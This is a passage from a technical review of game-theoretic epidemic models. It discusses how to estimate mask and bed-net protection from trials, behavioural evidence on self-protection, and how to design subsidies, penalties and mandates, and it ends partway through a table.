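The most direct way to estimate α is to give protection to randomly chosen individuals and change nothing for the people around them. Users and non-users then meet the same infected people, so their risks differ only because of the protection. *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with 4,647 adults in Norway, half of whom wore masks in crowded public places for two weeks. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*, 9 per cent of the mask group and 12 per cent of the others developed symptoms, a ratio of 0.75.

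Neither group wore masks at home or at work, so a mask may protect better than this while worn. If half of the participants' risk arose in public places, a mask with an α of 0.5 would give the same ratio. The right α for the model depends on the choice people face. If "protection" means wearing a mask in public and β covers all contacts, the right value is 0.75.

The difference between the groups was 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.2, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.89 to 0.57. In the running example at CP = 5, equilibrium prevalence would be 60 per cent at one end of this range and 29 per cent at the other.

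Participants knew whether they were wearing a mask and reported their own symptoms. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* suggests that people who felt protected may have been less inclined to blame a cough on an infection, and notes that the benefit was largest among those who already believed in masks. Solberg and colleagues found no significant effect on self-reported COVID-19, but their interval for the odds ratio, 0.58 to 1.98, is too wide to rule out either useful protection or harm.

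Comparing people who choose to wear masks with people who don't is much less reliable. *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Elgersma, Fretheim and colleagues, 2023) found that people who almost always wore a mask reported 40 per cent more COVID-19 than people who almost never did. The researchers attribute this to other differences between the groups. The earlier two-group example produced the same pattern because the mask wearers had more contacts.

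Unequal risk can also distort a randomised trial if the trial lasts long enough. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* defines a vaccine's effect exactly as the game defines α. The most exposed people catch the disease first, and faster in the unprotected group, so the people still uninfected in that group are increasingly those at low risk. This makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. In simulations in *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation*, a vaccine that halved the risk of infection appeared to reduce it by 38.5 per cent in one population and by 17 per cent in another where risk was more unequal. Estimates based on infections early in a trial are more accurate.

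### Estimating source control

In the running example, masks reduce an infected person's transmission rate by 23 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.5. Breath measurements suggest larger effects. *Relative efficacy of masks and respirators as source control* (2024) compared masked and unmasked breath samples from 44 volunteers with COVID-19 and found that one type of N95 respirator reduced exhaled virus by 98 per cent. In *Infectious Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) in Exhaled Aerosols*, a study of 49 cases, cloth and surgical masks reduced viral RNA by 48 per cent in fine particles and 77 per cent in coarse ones.

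Transmission can fall by a smaller proportion than the amount of exhaled virus. Suppose a dose D infects someone with probability 1 − e^(−D). Halving a very small dose roughly halves the risk, but halving a dose of 3 lowers it only from 95 to 78 per cent. Infected people may also take their masks off at home, where they have their closest contacts.

A trial can measure transmission itself by giving masks to sick people and following their contacts. MacIntyre, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Cluster randomised controlled trial to examine medical mask use as source control*, tried this with 245 patients with flu-like illness in Beijing, but 43 of the 122 patients in the control group also wore masks. If masks halved transmission and everyone in the mask group wore one, such a trial would show a reduction of only 39 per cent. Comparing patients by what they actually wore avoids this problem,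 but the groups being compared are then no longer randomly assigned.

### Why the Bangladesh result is not α

The largest mask trial measured the combined effect of wearer protection and source control. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) covered 342,183 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. For eight weeks, half of the villages received free masks, reminders in public places, and encouragement from local leaders. The share of people wearing a mask properly was 42.3 per cent in these villages and 13.3 per cent in the control villages. Symptomatic infections confirmed by antibody tests were 9.5 per cent less common in the villages that received masks.

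A modeller who entered 0.905 as α would badly underestimate the masks, because most people in the treated villages did not wear one and some people in the control villages did. Suppose that masks protect only their wearers and that everyone faces the same exposure. The ratio of infections between the two groups of villages is then

(1 − 0.423(1 − α))/(1 − 0.133(1 − α)),

which equals 0.905 when α is 0.69. If masks also reduce transmission from infected wearers by the same proportion, the ratio is the square of this expression, and α is 0.84. The trial cannot distinguish between the two. Its confidence interval is also wide: with protection of the wearer alone, it allows any α from 0.41 to 0.98.

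Both calculations ignore chains of infection, which can turn a small effect on each contact into a larger one over eight weeks. People in the treated villages also kept their distance slightly more often, and masks may have made some infections milder instead of preventing them.

Abaluck and colleagues randomised whole villages because randomising individuals would have missed the benefit of masks to other people. Their result is useful to a ministry considering the same programme, and a modeller can check a model against it by simulating villages with 13 and 42 per cent of people in masks and comparing the difference in infections with the trial's.

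Trials in which few people use the masks are even less useful for estimating α. In *Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims*, a trial with 7,687 participants, 25 per cent of the mask group and 14 per cent of the control group wore masks daily. If only daily users were protected, a mask that halved the wearer's risk would have made infections just 6 per cent lower in the mask group than in the control group. *Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections* pooled 18 randomised trials and found a risk ratio of 0.977, not significantly different from 1. This average is not an estimate of α either, because the trials differed in how much people used the masks and in whom the masks were meant to protect.

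### Direct and indirect protection from bed nets

For insecticide-treated bed nets, Unwin, Sherrard-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the direct and indirect protection provided by insecticide treated bed nets*, used a malaria model to separate what a net does for its user from what it does for everyone else. In a community where each person receives 100 infectious mosquito bites a year without nets, their estimates imply the following numbers:

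| Person | Infectious bites per year |
|---|---|
| The only net user in the community | 38 |
| User, when 80% of people use nets | 11 |
| Non-user, when 80% of people use nets | 26 |
| Average person, when 80% of people use nets | 13 |

α compares a net user with a non-user who faces the same mosquitoes. It is 0.38 when only one person uses a net and 0.42 (11/26) when most people do. A trial comparing communities with and without nets would instead find a ratio of 0.13.

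The table also shows how strongly nets act as strategic substitutes. A net saves its user 62 infectious bites a year if nobody else has one, but only 15 if 80 per cent of people do. Someone without a net in a community with 80 per cent coverage is safer than the only net user in a community.

A modeller who uses the game for treated nets must change it so that infection risk falls directly as more people use them. Unlike a healthy person's mask, a treated net protects others immediately, because it kills mosquitoes whoever sleeps under it. Untreated nets may instead drive mosquitoes towards people without nets. When 80 per cent of people use untreated nets, the central estimate is that non-users receive 12 per cent fewer infectious bites, but the uncertainty interval includes a small increase.

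Field evidence supports the community effect. Unwin and colleagues cite a randomised trial in western Kenya, in which people without nets who lived within 300 metres of areas with nets had a similar reduction in malaria. *Effects of community-level bed net coverage on malaria morbidity in Lilongwe, Malawi* also found that community use had benefits beyond those of a person's own net. In household surveys, however, users and non-users differed significantly only where malaria was moderately common, and then by about 3 percentage points. Unwin and colleagues' model overstates this difference, perhaps because people don't use their nets every night.

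### Costs, losses and perceived prevalence

If infected people protect themselves, the Nash equilibrium depends only on the ratio of CP to L, which is easier to estimate than either number alone. Researchers can ask people at what daily risk of infection they would start wearing a mask. If the answer is λ, then CP/L = (1 − α)λ. In the running example, λ is 11.4 per cent at CP = 5, so an infection is as bad as 16 days of wearing a mask. For someone who would start wearing a mask at a daily risk of 1 per cent, an infection is as bad as 182 days of wearing one.

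In *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine*, McCool, Mkandawire and colleagues (2026) plan to use a similar survey to set the rewards in a phone-based epidemic game. They will look for the difference in reward at which half of respondents switch from quarantine to staying active.

The shop price is a poor measure of CP, which also includes discomfort, inconvenience and what other people think. Surgical masks cost the Bangladesh programme 13 cents each and villagers got them free, yet fewer than half of the people observed wore one.

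Surveys that ask people whether they protect themselves can also mislead. Abaluck and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which 88 per cent of people said they wore masks in public, but observers counted 10 per cent. In the running example, a modeller would calculate the cost CP as about 5 from the reported share and about 12.7 from the observed share.

The model should use perceived prevalence in the payoffs and true prevalence in the disease equation. If people think the disease is half as common as it is, they start wearing masks at twice the prevalence at which they would if they perceived it correctly. At CP = 5, prevalence then settles at 45.5 per cent instead of 22.7 per cent. Halving L would have the same effect, so the modeller cannot tell from observed choices which is responsible and has to ask people directly how likely they think infection is.

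Official case counts can't replace this question. In Bangladesh they were probably too low by a factor of 10 to 100, and people may or may not have allowed for that. Beckage, Gross and colleagues, in *Centering human cognition in epidemiological models*, write that people get used to a danger and give less weight to news about it over time. One survey at the start of an epidemic is therefore unlikely to be enough. They also consider the behavioural data limited, especially on differences between social groups.

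### Do people protect themselves more as risk rises?

Behavioural assumptions are easier to test in an experiment, where the researcher sets the costs and knows the true risk. *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* (Chen, Griffith and colleagues, 2013) reports on two SIS epidemics among paid online players, with 53 people in each. A player earned 60 cents per round while healthy and 10 cents while infected. Each game had 45 rounds, and an infection lasted four of them. Healthy players could buy one round of complete protection for 35 cents in one game and 45 cents in the other. Without it, their risk of infection was 0.8 times the share of players infected.

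Players responded to both cost and risk. In most versions of the analysis, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to protect themselves in the game where protection cost less. When reported prevalence rose by 10 points, the probability of protection rose by 4 to 5 points in round 10 and by 22 to 23 points at the end of the game.

This supports the direction of the prediction but not its form. Identical players who maximised their earnings would all start protecting themselves at the same prevalence, but most players did not follow such a threshold. The logit rule fits a gradual response better, but its rationality parameter σ would have to grow about fivefold during the game.

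The payoffs can also be used to test how far ahead the players looked. A myopic player who counted the full loss from an infection, 200 cents, would buy protection when prevalence was above 22 per cent in the cheaper game and 28 per cent in the other. A player who planned ahead would count a smaller loss and, if she expected prevalence to stay the same, would buy protection only above 73 per cent in the cheaper game and never in the other. Even if nobody protected themselves, prevalence would settle at about 69 per cent, so players who planned ahead in this way would hardly ever have paid for protection. Many of the real players did pay, which favours the myopic model, although a strong dislike of risk could also explain this.

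Neither version explains why past infections mattered. Players who had been infected after half of their risky choices were 12.5 percentage points more likely to protect themselves than players infected after a quarter of theirs, although all of them knew the formula for the risk. Players also grew tired of protection when the disease was rare. At a constant prevalence of 20 per cent, the probability of protection fell by 6 to 10 percentage points every ten rounds.

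Each cost was tested in only one epidemic, so part of the difference between the two games may be chance. About a third of the players rarely clicked a button, and when a player didn't click, the program recorded the risky action. *Spontaneous social distancing in response to a simulated epidemic* provides separate evidence from 230 people, who each controlled one member of a simulated population of 2,500 and reduced their contacts in response to infection. The computer controlled everyone else, so concern for other players can't explain the result.

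### Do people protect themselves less when others do?

Vaccination games test this second prediction more directly. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, 269 students at Rutgers University played 24 rounds in groups of eight to ten. Players lost points for vaccinating and more points for becoming infected, and the risk of infection depended on how many people in the group had vaccinated. As predicted, players were less likely to vaccinate after a round in which more of their group had done so.

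*Heterogeneous vulnerability and vaccination behavior* (2025) found that some players always vaccinated, whatever the others did. A model can treat such people as a fixed vaccinated share of the population, but subsidizing them does not increase vaccination.

Players also show concern for others in the interactive vaccination game, or I-Vax. In the version used in *Vaccination as a social contract*, players start with 100 points. A player who vaccinates loses 10 points and has a 45 per cent chance of a side effect that takes away another 15, while the risk of not vaccinating depends on other players' choices. *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*, a review, reports that in laboratory sessions of the game, players who generally care about other people's payoffs vaccinated more often than self-interested players. *Vaccination as a social contract* found that vaccinated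 players were less generous towards unvaccinated players, which suggests that they saw vaccination as a duty.

Researchers have since moved such games out of the laboratory. *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild* followed 494 people for 12 weeks as a fictional disease spread between their phones by Bluetooth. The participants responded to information about other players' choices and the consequences.

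Other people's protection can affect a person by lowering her risk and by showing her what is normal. The experiment that McCool and colleagues plan for 2027 will vary the two kinds of information separately. Some players will see infections and quarantine decisions among their own contacts, and others will see figures for the whole group. Each player will also have a randomly chosen loss from infection, which tests the effect of L directly. With the minimum of about 150 players, however, the experiment could detect only large effects.

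### Evidence from real epidemics

*The Responsiveness of the Demand for Condoms to the Local Prevalence of AIDS* (Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson, 1996) used a national US survey that followed young adults over several years. Condom use rose more where AIDS was more common, and the response grew stronger over time. This fits the game's prediction, but states with more AIDS may also have had more public campaigns and more open discussion of the disease.

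*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used phone location data to compare visits to similar businesses across borders between areas with different COVID-19 rules. Visits fell by 60 per cent overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Much of the rest seemed to come from fear of infection, since visits began to fall before the restrictions and fell further in counties with more deaths.

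"Voluntary" here means only that no local order required the change. It includes people who stayed at home to protect their parents, and people whose employers closed the office. The fall began when few people were infected, so people must have been reacting to news from elsewhere or to what they expected to happen next, rather than just to current prevalence.

In Bangladesh, mask-wearing fell while reported cases rose. Observers saw 51 per cent of people wearing a mask in late May 2020 and 26 per cent in late June, although the government had made masks compulsory in between. Fatigue, lower perceived risk or weak enforcement could explain the drop, but a model which assumes that the burden of wearing a mask stays constant and that people's beliefs are accurate could not.

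### Altruism, norms and habit

The model can include simple altruism. Someone who gets satisfaction from wearing a mask to protect others has a lower CP, while someone who worries about whom she would infect has a larger L. In Bangladesh, however, messages about protecting others raised mask-wearing no more than messages about protecting oneself. People may still care about others even if such messages don't make them care more.

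Norms are harder to include because they make the cost depend on what others do. Suppose a mask costs its wearer 15 when no other healthy person wears one and 2 when all of them do, with the cost falling steadily in between. The running example then has two stable equilibria. In one, no healthy person wears a mask and prevalence is 60 per cent. In the other, all healthy people wear masks and prevalence is 11.1 per cent. If more than about 24 per cent of healthy people start wearing masks, the rest have reason to do the same. A modeller who measured the cost where masks were rare would enter 15 in the model and wrongly conclude that masks could never catch on.

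The Bangladesh trial gives some support to this kind of model. In an early pilot, free masks and information without reminders in public places had a much smaller effect than the full programme, and Abaluck and colleagues estimate that the reminders accounted for about two thirds of the increase in mask-wearing. This comparison was not randomised. Three to four months after the programme ended, mask-wearing was still 10 percentage points higher in the treated villages, which could be due to a new norm or to habit. *A new experimental approach to manipulate social identity and social norms* separates norms from other influences by placing players in a virtual world where most of their own group either follow health rules or ignore them.

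A single constant CP can't represent habit or the effect of past infections. To include habit, the model has to keep track of what people did before, for example by giving those who wore a mask yesterday a lower cost today. It would also have to keep track of past infections, perhaps through a higher perceived risk that fades with time.

A modeller who adjusts the costs after seeing what people did can explain almost any behaviour. *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (2025) notes that researchers have compared some game-theoretic models with empirical data, but a close fit to the data used for calibration is weak evidence. A stricter test is to estimate the costs in one setting and predict behaviour in another. For instance, a modeller could fit the players' responses in Chen and colleagues' 35-cent game, change only the price to 45 cents, and compare the predicted prevalence and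 protection with the results of the 45-cent game.

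## Setting subsidies, taxes and penalties

Once a model predicts how people respond to the cost of protection, a planner can use it to decide how much to change that cost. Economists usually recommend a corrective price, which charges people for the harm they cause others or pays them for the benefit they provide. For example, the planner could give people who wear masks a subsidy equal to the benefit to others, or charge people who don't a tax of the same size. Schnyder and colleagues note that such taxes and subsidies can align a Nash equilibrium with the best collective outcome.

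### How large the subsidy must be

In the running example, the penalty CU already makes infected people wear masks, so a subsidy only has to persuade healthy people. When everybody wears a mask, one healthy person's mask saves the population 19.6 per day, but she counts only 2.44 of this as her own benefit. The corrective subsidy is the difference, about 17.1 per day.

At CP = 5, this subsidy would pay her 12.1 more per day than the mask costs her. A much smaller subsidy would have the same effect, because she can only choose whether to wear a mask. By the equilibrium formulas of Satapathi and colleagues, all healthy people wear masks if the net cost to them is at most 2.44. The smallest sufficient subsidy, calculated from these formulas, is 2.56 per user per day at CP = 5 and 12.56 at CP = 15. The larger subsidy works without the planner knowing CP, because a payment of 17.1 persuades all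 healthy people to wear masks at any cost up to 19.6, the highest cost at which this planner wants them to.

The following table shows the calculated effect of different subsidies at CP = 15. The average cost includes the full 15 for each mask, whoever pays for it.

| Subsidy per user | Net cost to the user | Prevalence | Susceptible people unprotected | Average cost per person | Subsidy bill per person |
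|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 60.0% | 100% | 18.60 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 13.2 | 60.0% | 100% | 18.60 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 10 | 45.5% | 52% | 18.06 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 22.7% | 12% | 17.21 | 9.05 |
| 12.56 | 2.44 | 11.1% | 0% | 16.78 | 12.56 |
| 15 | 0 | 11.1% | 0% | 16.78 | 15.00 |

The first 1.8 units of subsidy have no effect, because masks are still too expensive for healthy people even at a prevalence of 60 per cent. After that, each additional unit lowers prevalence by 4.5 percentage points. Raising the subsidy above 12.56 does not lower prevalence further, because everyone already wears a mask.

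The planner has to keep paying the subsidy to keep prevalence low, because people have less reason of their own to wear a mask when there are fewer infections. If the payments stopped at CP = 5 and everyone reacted immediately, prevalence would rise from 11.1 per cent back to 22.7 per cent in about three days.

People who plan ahead need a slightly larger subsidy, 2.83 instead of 2.56 at CP = 5, because they count an infection as a smaller loss. Private and collective interests differ much more in Toxvaerd's model, where protection works perfectly. In the earlier example, a permanent subsidy would have to cover 94 per cent of the cost of protection to make people switch at the planner's critical prevalence. Individuals and the planner follow the same kind of rule, so this constant subsidy would also reproduce the planner's path to the steady state.

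### Paying for it

A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to mask wearers, so it is not itself a loss to the population. But taxes are costly to collect and can discourage work. At CP = 5, universal protection saves 1.38 per person per day and the subsidy costs 2.56, so the programme is worthwhile if raising one unit of revenue wastes less than 0.54. At CP = 15, universal protection saves 1.82 but the subsidy costs 12.56, so the waste must be below 0.15.

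At CP = 5, about 90 per cent of the population would wear a mask without a subsidy, so most of the money goes to them, and the planner spends 27 per day for each additional user. A tax of 2.56 on people without masks would give the same incentive. The planner would pay only for enforcement, and nobody would owe the tax if it got everyone to wear a mask.

The modeller should count each cost once, whoever bears it. Chalub and colleagues let the state pay any share of a vaccine's cost, but their measure of social cost includes only the state's share. The same vaccinations therefore appear to cost society more when the state pays for them instead of parents.

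### Which diseases justify the largest subsidies

*Optimal Subsidies for Prevention of Infectious Disease* combines an epidemic model with a market for protection. It finds that the externality is largest when a disease is just transmissible enough to persist, so the best subsidies are higher for serious but rare diseases than for milder, more common ones. Rough calibrations suggest that subsidies for vaccines, condoms and mosquito nets should perhaps be much larger than they are.

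The running example shows the same pattern. Suppose that masks cost 15 and no healthy person wears one. If one healthy person put on a mask, the population would save about 17 per day, however transmissible the disease is. With an R0 of 2.5, the wearer gains 13.2 of this and others gain 3.9. With an R0 of 1.05, the wearer gains only 0.4 and others gain 16.6. She is unlikely to catch a disease that barely persists, but a case she prevents might have started a long chain of infections. When a disease spreads easily, most people in that chain would soon have caught it from someone else anyway.

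This creates a political difficulty, because the case for a subsidy is strongest when people see little of the disease.

### Crowding out

Toxvaerd warns that subsidizing some people's protection tends to crowd out other people's, because protection is a strategic substitute in the steady state.

In the running example, the effect can be complete. Suppose that at CP = 5 the planner pays half the population enough that they always wear masks. The others still find a mask worthwhile only when prevalence is above 22.7 per cent. Among these others, the share of susceptible people who are unprotected rises from 12 to 25 per cent, and prevalence doesn't change. The planner could pay up to 85 per cent of the population without preventing any infections in the long run. Beyond that point, all the others have stopped wearing masks, so further payments reduce prevalence.

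Crowding out is complete here because people are identical. If their contacts or costs differed, only those nearly indifferent between protecting themselves and not would stop, and some of the reduction in prevalence would remain. Crowding out also requires that some people protect themselves without a subsidy. At CP = 15 no healthy person does, so paying half the population to wear masks lowers prevalence from 60 to 41 per cent. A partial subsidy therefore achieves most where voluntary protection is rare.

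A subsidy for everyone avoids the problem, since it lowers the prevalence at which each person is indifferent between protecting themselves and not. Toxvaerd finds the same in his model, where a lower cost of protection always reduces steady-state prevalence. He also suggests subsidizing treatment instead, because one person's treatment can make others more inclined to seek it. But this suggestion rests on comparing a model that has only protection with one that has only treatment, and a real planner would usually have both.

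### Why subsidies struggle to eradicate a disease

Private demand for protection disappears as a disease dies out. Geoffard and Philipson argued in *Disease Eradication* (1995; journal version 1997) that not everyone will buy even a perfect vaccine at a positive price.

Bauch and Earn's formula shows how this limits what a subsidy can achieve. In the earlier example, voluntary coverage stopped at about 56 per cent, short of the 60 per cent needed for eradication. Cutting the vaccine's burden on parents, which includes both its price and the risk of side effects, by nine tenths raises coverage to only 59.6 per cent. Making the vaccine free doesn't remove the risk of side effects, so the planner may have to pay people to take it.

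If masks were better, with α at 0.3 instead of 0.45, universal use would eliminate the disease in the running example. At CP = 5, a subsidy of 4 would reduce prevalence to 3.6 per cent, and one of 4.9 would reduce it to 0.4 per cent. Only a subsidy that covers the whole cost, including the discomfort, can eliminate the disease. The planner could then stop paying, provided nobody reintroduced the disease.

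Penalties have a similar limit. In the computer security game of *Evolutionary Poisson Games for Controlling Large Population Behaviors*, owners pay C for protection, while unprotected owners lose K if a virus spreads. K can be the cost of repairs or a penalty set by the system's designer. Owners are indifferent when the probability that the virus spreads is C/K. A penalty of twice the price of protection therefore leaves a 50 per cent chance that the virus spreads, and a penalty of ten times the price leaves 10 per cent. No finite penalty makes it zero. (The paper remarks at one point that fewer people go unprotected when protection costs more, but its own equations imply the opposite.)

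Vaccines that arrive in the middle of an outbreak are an exception. Even if every other healthy person is vaccinated, the last one can still catch the disease from people who were already infected, so she may be willing to pay for the vaccine.

### Penalizing infected people who go unprotected

Penalizing infected people who don't wear masks can raise prevalence, even though they are the ones who transmit the disease. If infected people have no other reason to wear a mask and CP = 15, any expected penalty above 15 makes them all wear one, and prevalence rises from 52.4 to 60 per cent.

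Without the penalty, infected people spread the disease more easily, and 64 per cent of susceptible people wear masks. With the penalty, infected people's masks cut the transmission rate by 23 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.5. A susceptible person's mask is then worth at most 13.2 per day, and all susceptible people stop wearing masks. Their masks had cut transmission by 35 per cent, more than the masks of infected people do.

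The effect depends on the cost of protection, as the following calculated values show.

| CP | Prevalence without the penalty | Prevalence with the penalty | Average cost without | Average cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.6% | 13.6% | 7.11 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 31.6% | 22.7% | 8.48 | 8.16 |
| 8 | 31.6% | 36.4% | 10.53 | 12.17 |
| 15 | 52.4% | 60.0% | 12.97 | 18.60 |
| 20 | 69.2% | 60.0% | 11.08 | 21.60 |

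The penalty raises prevalence when CP is between about 7 and 17. It raises the average cost whenever CP is above about 5.4, because infected people then pay for masks that do too little good. Nobody pays the penalty in these calculations, since all infected people comply.

At low costs, a penalty works well together with a subsidy. At CP = 5 without the penalty, all healthy people already wear masks, so a subsidy could influence only the infected. They gain nothing from a mask, so the subsidy would have to cover the full cost of 5. With the penalty, a subsidy of 2.56 is enough to get everyone to wear a mask.

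Also, the authorities can penalize only people they know to be infected. If half of the infected escape the penalty at CP = 15, prevalence is 59.3 per cent, so a half-enforced penalty still has most of the unwanted effect.

### When the planner moves first

So far, the planner has chosen a single number for a population in a steady state. During an outbreak, the planner has to anticipate how people will respond over time. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy first, knowing that the others will respond to it. In a planner-led mean-field game, the population responds with a mean-field equilibrium, and the planner picks the policy whose equilibrium gives the best result.

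Aurell, Carmona and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics*, modeled an SIR outbreak in which a regulator announces recommended levels of social contact for susceptible, infected and recovered people, along with a payment at the end. People can deviate from the recommendation, but their loss grows with the square of the deviation. They reject the policy if their expected loss under it is above a certain limit.

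Infected and recovered people follow the recommendation exactly, because they have no infection left to avoid. A susceptible person chooses the contact level

rS − (β/k) rI y (VI − VS),

where rS and rI are the recommended levels for susceptible and infected people, k measures how costly it is to deviate, and VI − VS is the extra future loss from being infected. She therefore meets fewer people than the regulator recommends, especially when prevalence is high or infected people are allowed many contacts. In one passage, Aurell and colleagues describe people as cheating a little towards more contact, but in their basic model this formula implies the reverse.

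The final payment has to compensate people for their expected losses, or they would reject the policy. Those losses therefore become part of the regulator's own costs, so even a regulator who cared only about the number of infections would have to consider how unpleasant the restrictions are.

Before looking for the best policy, Aurell and colleagues compared some fixed policies, with an R0 of 2.5 and 10 per cent of people infected at the start. Voluntary caution alone reduced infections compared with an uncontrolled epidemic. A ten-day lockdown at the start reduced them most, although a second peak followed around day 28. They conclude that early action is more effective. However, the late lockdown they tested began on day 40 of 50, long after the first peak at around day 15, so the comparison gives little evidence about a lockdown that comes a week or two late.

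They then solved the full game with neural networks, because calculating a separate equilibrium for every possible policy would take too long. In a version with deaths, susceptible people again chose less contact than recommended, so a regulator who assumed people would follow its recommendations exactly would misjudge both the epidemic and the restrictions needed.

The planner can also set a legal limit on contact instead of a price. Vijayan (2021), in *Differential Games in Spread of Covid-19*, models a limit that people must obey but may stay below, so it has an effect only if it is stricter than what they would choose themselves. Leaving aside effects on the future, the planner's limit is half the voluntary level, because the risk of a meeting depends on how much both people expose themselves, and each ignores the risk to the other. If people would cut their exposure to 60 per cent of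 normal, for example, the planner would allow 30 per cent.

### Trials of payments and free bed nets

In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues report a randomised trial with 8,286 people in Sweden. They offered some participants 24 dollars to get vaccinated and used official vaccination records to see who did. The offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 per cent, so it persuaded roughly one in seven of those who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

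In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, behavioural nudges without payment made more people say they intended to get vaccinated, but the increase in actual vaccinations was small and not statistically significant. A trial that measured only intentions would have overstated the nudges' effect.

Payments of this kind cost a lot per additional vaccination. If everyone who got vaccinated received 24 dollars, about 94 per cent of the money would go to people who would have been vaccinated anyway, and each additional vaccination would cost about 430 dollars. That may still be cheap compared with the cost of a serious illness.

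The trial does not test crowding out, because participants with and without the offer faced the same epidemic. A national programme might reduce infections enough to make other people less willing to vaccinate. VoxEU's *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations, nudges do not* also cautions that people might respond differently if a government or company made the offer.

The price of bed nets had a much larger effect in Kenya. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Cohen and Dupas (2010) randomised the price at which prenatal clinics sold insecticide-treated nets to pregnant women. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing*, the share of women who took a net fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to 60 cents. At 75 cents, the price in Kenya at the time, demand was 75 per cent lower than when nets were free.

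Only about a quarter of the women who took a free net would have bought one at the usual price, so little of the extra subsidy went to those who would have paid anyway. This differs from Sweden, where most people already wanted the vaccine.

The trial found no evidence for the argument that charging a small price keeps nets away from people who don't need them or won't use them. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who paid, and those who paid more were no sicker, judging by rates of anaemia. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* concludes that free distribution is more cost-effective, given that the whole community benefits when many people use nets. It adds that this and similar research helped persuade policymakers to lower fees for preventive health products.

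Free masks may achieve less, because the price is often a small part of the cost of wearing one. Suppose that 1 of the 15 units in the running example is the price and the other 14 are discomfort. Giving masks away then lowers the cost to 14, which is still too high for any healthy person to wear one, and prevalence stays at 60 per cent. To lower the cost further, a planner has to pay people to wear masks, and use is much harder to observe than a sale.

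### Choosing between subsidies, penalties and mandates

The measures differ in what the planner has to know and in who bears the cost.

| Measure | What the planner must observe | Cost to the planner | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for users | Purchases, or use if discomfort is the main cost | High, since existing users also receive it | Taxpayers |
| Penalty for infected people without protection | Who is infected and whether they use protection | Testing and enforcement | People who are already ill |
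| Tax on everyone without protection | Who goes unprotected | Enforcement, partly offset by revenue | People who find protection difficult or expensive |
| Mandate | Who goes unprotected | Enforcement | Everyone, including people with very high costs |

A penalty for infected people requires the most information. It also gives people a reason to avoid being tested, since the authorities cannot penalize an undetected infection. A subsidy does not depend on anyone's health, and people have a reason to show that they qualify for it.

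A mandate needs a penalty to deter violations. At CP = 5, a healthy person gains 2.56 per day by taking off her mask when everybody else wears one. If inspectors catch one in a hundred violations, the fine must be at least 256 to offset that gain, which is more than three times the loss from an infection. People may find such a fine unjust, and it would be hardest on the poorest. A smaller fine would require more inspectors, to catch a larger share of violations.

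Mandates are more reliable than subsidies if the planner has misjudged the average cost of protection, CP. If the planner pays a subsidy of 2.56 because it believes CP is 5, but CP is really 6, some people go unprotected and prevalence settles at 15.6 per cent instead of 11.1. A well-enforced mandate would still achieve universal protection. But a mandate also applies to people for whom a mask is a serious burden, such as those with breathing difficulties. Under a subsidy, these people can decline the money and go without a mask. A mandate with medical exemptions has nearly the same effect, but doctors then have to decide who qualifies.

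A planner who knows how many contacts people have can pay only those who need persuading. In the earlier example with two groups, people with 15 contacts already wear masks at CP = 5, while people with 5 contacts do not. A subsidy of 2.12 for the second group is enough to get everyone to wear a mask. Prevalence drops from 34.6 to 21.8 per cent, and the subsidy costs only 1.06 per person per day. But all the money goes to the people at lowest risk, while people with many contacts, such as bus drivers, get nothing because they already wear masks. People would also have a reason to understate how many contacts they have.

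## Adjusting rewards as the epidemic changes

A fixed subsidy can move a population to a better steady state, but it gives the planner little control over what happens on the way. Infections may rise far above their final level before settling. The planner can instead change the payments as the epidemic develops. Martins, Certório and La (2023), in *Epidemic population games and evolutionary dynamics*, work out how to do this within a long-run budget. They call the combination of disease, choices and changing payments an epidemic population game.

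### The design problem

People choose among several strategies, such as staying at home, wearing a mask or taking no precautions. Strategy i has a transmission rate βi and costs its user ci per day more than the riskiest strategy, which is also the cheapest. If a share xi of the population uses strategy i, the average transmission rate B is the sum of all the βi xi. The disease follows an SIRS model:

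dy/dt = [B(1 − y − R) − σ]y

dR/dt = γy − ωR

Here R is the share of people who have recovered and are immune, and ω is the rate at which they lose immunity. The rate σ at which people leave the infected group is the recovery rate γ plus a tiny allowance for births. (It has nothing to do with the rationality parameter σ of the logit rule.) For a constant B above σ, prevalence settles at

y = η(1 − σ/B), where η = ω/(ω + γ).

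The planner pays ri per day to users of strategy i, whose payoff is ri − ci. The payoff does not include the risk of infection, so people in this model, unlike those in the running example, never take precautions out of fear. Without payments, everyone ends up using the riskiest strategy.

To make people willing to use strategy i, the planner has to cover its extra cost ci. The planner therefore chooses the shares xi that minimize B while keeping the sum of all the ci xi within the budget. Since endemic prevalence rises with B, this also gives the lowest endemic prevalence the planner can afford.

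To illustrate the problem, Martins and colleagues use two strategies with transmission rates of 0.15 and 0.19. The safer one costs 0.2 more per day. Both σ and γ are 0.1, and ω is 0.005, so immunity lasts 200 days on average. The following values are calculated from the formulas above.

| Budget per person per day | Share using the safer strategy | Average transmission rate | Endemic prevalence |
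|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.19 | 2.26% |
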